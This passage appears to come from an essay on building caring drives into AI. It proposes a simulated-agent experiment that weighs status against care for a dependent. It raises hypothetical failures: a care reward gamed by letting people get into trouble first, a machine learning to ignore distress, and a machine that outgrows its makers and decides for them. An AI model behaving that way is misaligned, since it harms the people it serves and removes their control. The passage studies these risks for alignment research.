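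Such cues would work badly for a machine that met most people through text. A person typing a request for help would provide no face, voice or touch, but a chatbot could have a sad cartoon face and a human voice. Anyone who wanted the machine's help could exploit this. Byrnes also thinks people sometimes avoid seeing others as deserving sympathy because thinking about their suffering is unpleasant. A machine that disliked human distress might likewise learn to stop noticing it.

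Balogh avoids favouritism by describing each person to the network only by their situation, such as whether they need water and how much time is left. The same judgements then apply to two people or a hundred. When an action affects several people, the network uses the lowest of their scores, so it can't make up for harming one person by pleasing another. But the simulation supplies the information about who is in need, and working that out is the hard part in the real world.

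The designers must also decide whether care needs a trigger. A drive that is always on would avoid a relapse like that of male mice. If only signs of helplessness triggered the machine's care, people would lose that care as they became independent. If the machine were rewarded each time it relieved someone's distress, it could get more reward by letting them get into trouble first. It would be safer to reward it for how well the person was doing, whether or not it had helped.

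*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) casts people as the parents and asks how AI companies could raise machines while supporting their autonomy. This is compatible with Hinton's proposal if the roles change over time, as Gopnik expects. But a machine that outgrew its makers might see them as elderly parents whose wishes matter but whose decisions it can make for them.

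### Three designs to compare

Researchers could test whether a machine needs a competitive youth by training small agents in simulated worlds. None of the work described above has tried this. The agents would gather food and could challenge one another for places in a ranking. Both sides would lose food in a challenge, so an agent that cared only about eating would avoid it unless higher rank brought more food. Some worlds would also contain a dependent that could not feed itself.

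Each agent's reward would be the food it gained, plus *w* times its gain in rank, plus *c* times the improvement in the dependent's condition. The table lists the three designs, with a permanently young agent for comparison.

| Design | Status weight *w* | Care weight *c* |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently young | 1.0 | 0 |
| Fixed low status weight | 0.4 | 0 |
| Scheduled decline | Falls gradually from 1.0 to 0.4 | 0 |
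| Cue-triggered care | 1.0, then 0.4 once a dependent arrives | 0, then 3 once a dependent arrives |

All the agents would train for the same number of steps, and the researchers would repeat each design many times from different random starting points. They would then stop the learning and count challenges in new worlds where rank brought no food. Both designs end at a weight of 0.4, so if the agents with a scheduled decline challenged others more often than those with a fixed low weight, habits from their youth would have outlasted the drive. The researchers should also run a version with continued learning to see how quickly those habits fade.

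The third design changes two weights at once, so the researchers would also need versions that each change only one. They could then test the risk of parental rivalry by letting only high-ranking agents feed their dependents. If the formula above is a good guide, the caring agents should then compete at least as hard as the permanently young ones. The researchers could also remove the dependent to see whether the agents return to fighting for rank, and replace it with an unfamiliar one to see how far their care extends.

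Competing when young might also be useful, because an agent that has never competed might not know how to respond when somebody attacks it or its dependent. The researchers could introduce an aggressive newcomer and compare how well each design protected its food and its dependent, and how long it kept fighting after the newcomer left.

The tests should include situations that the agents rarely met in training. When Balogh trained the mother network only on what the child usually did, its error was about one in a million on those actions but 13 to 27 per cent across all combinations of situation and action. Training the mother network on actions the child had not chosen removed the problem. An agent that rarely fights in its usual world may similarly have learned very little about when not to fight.
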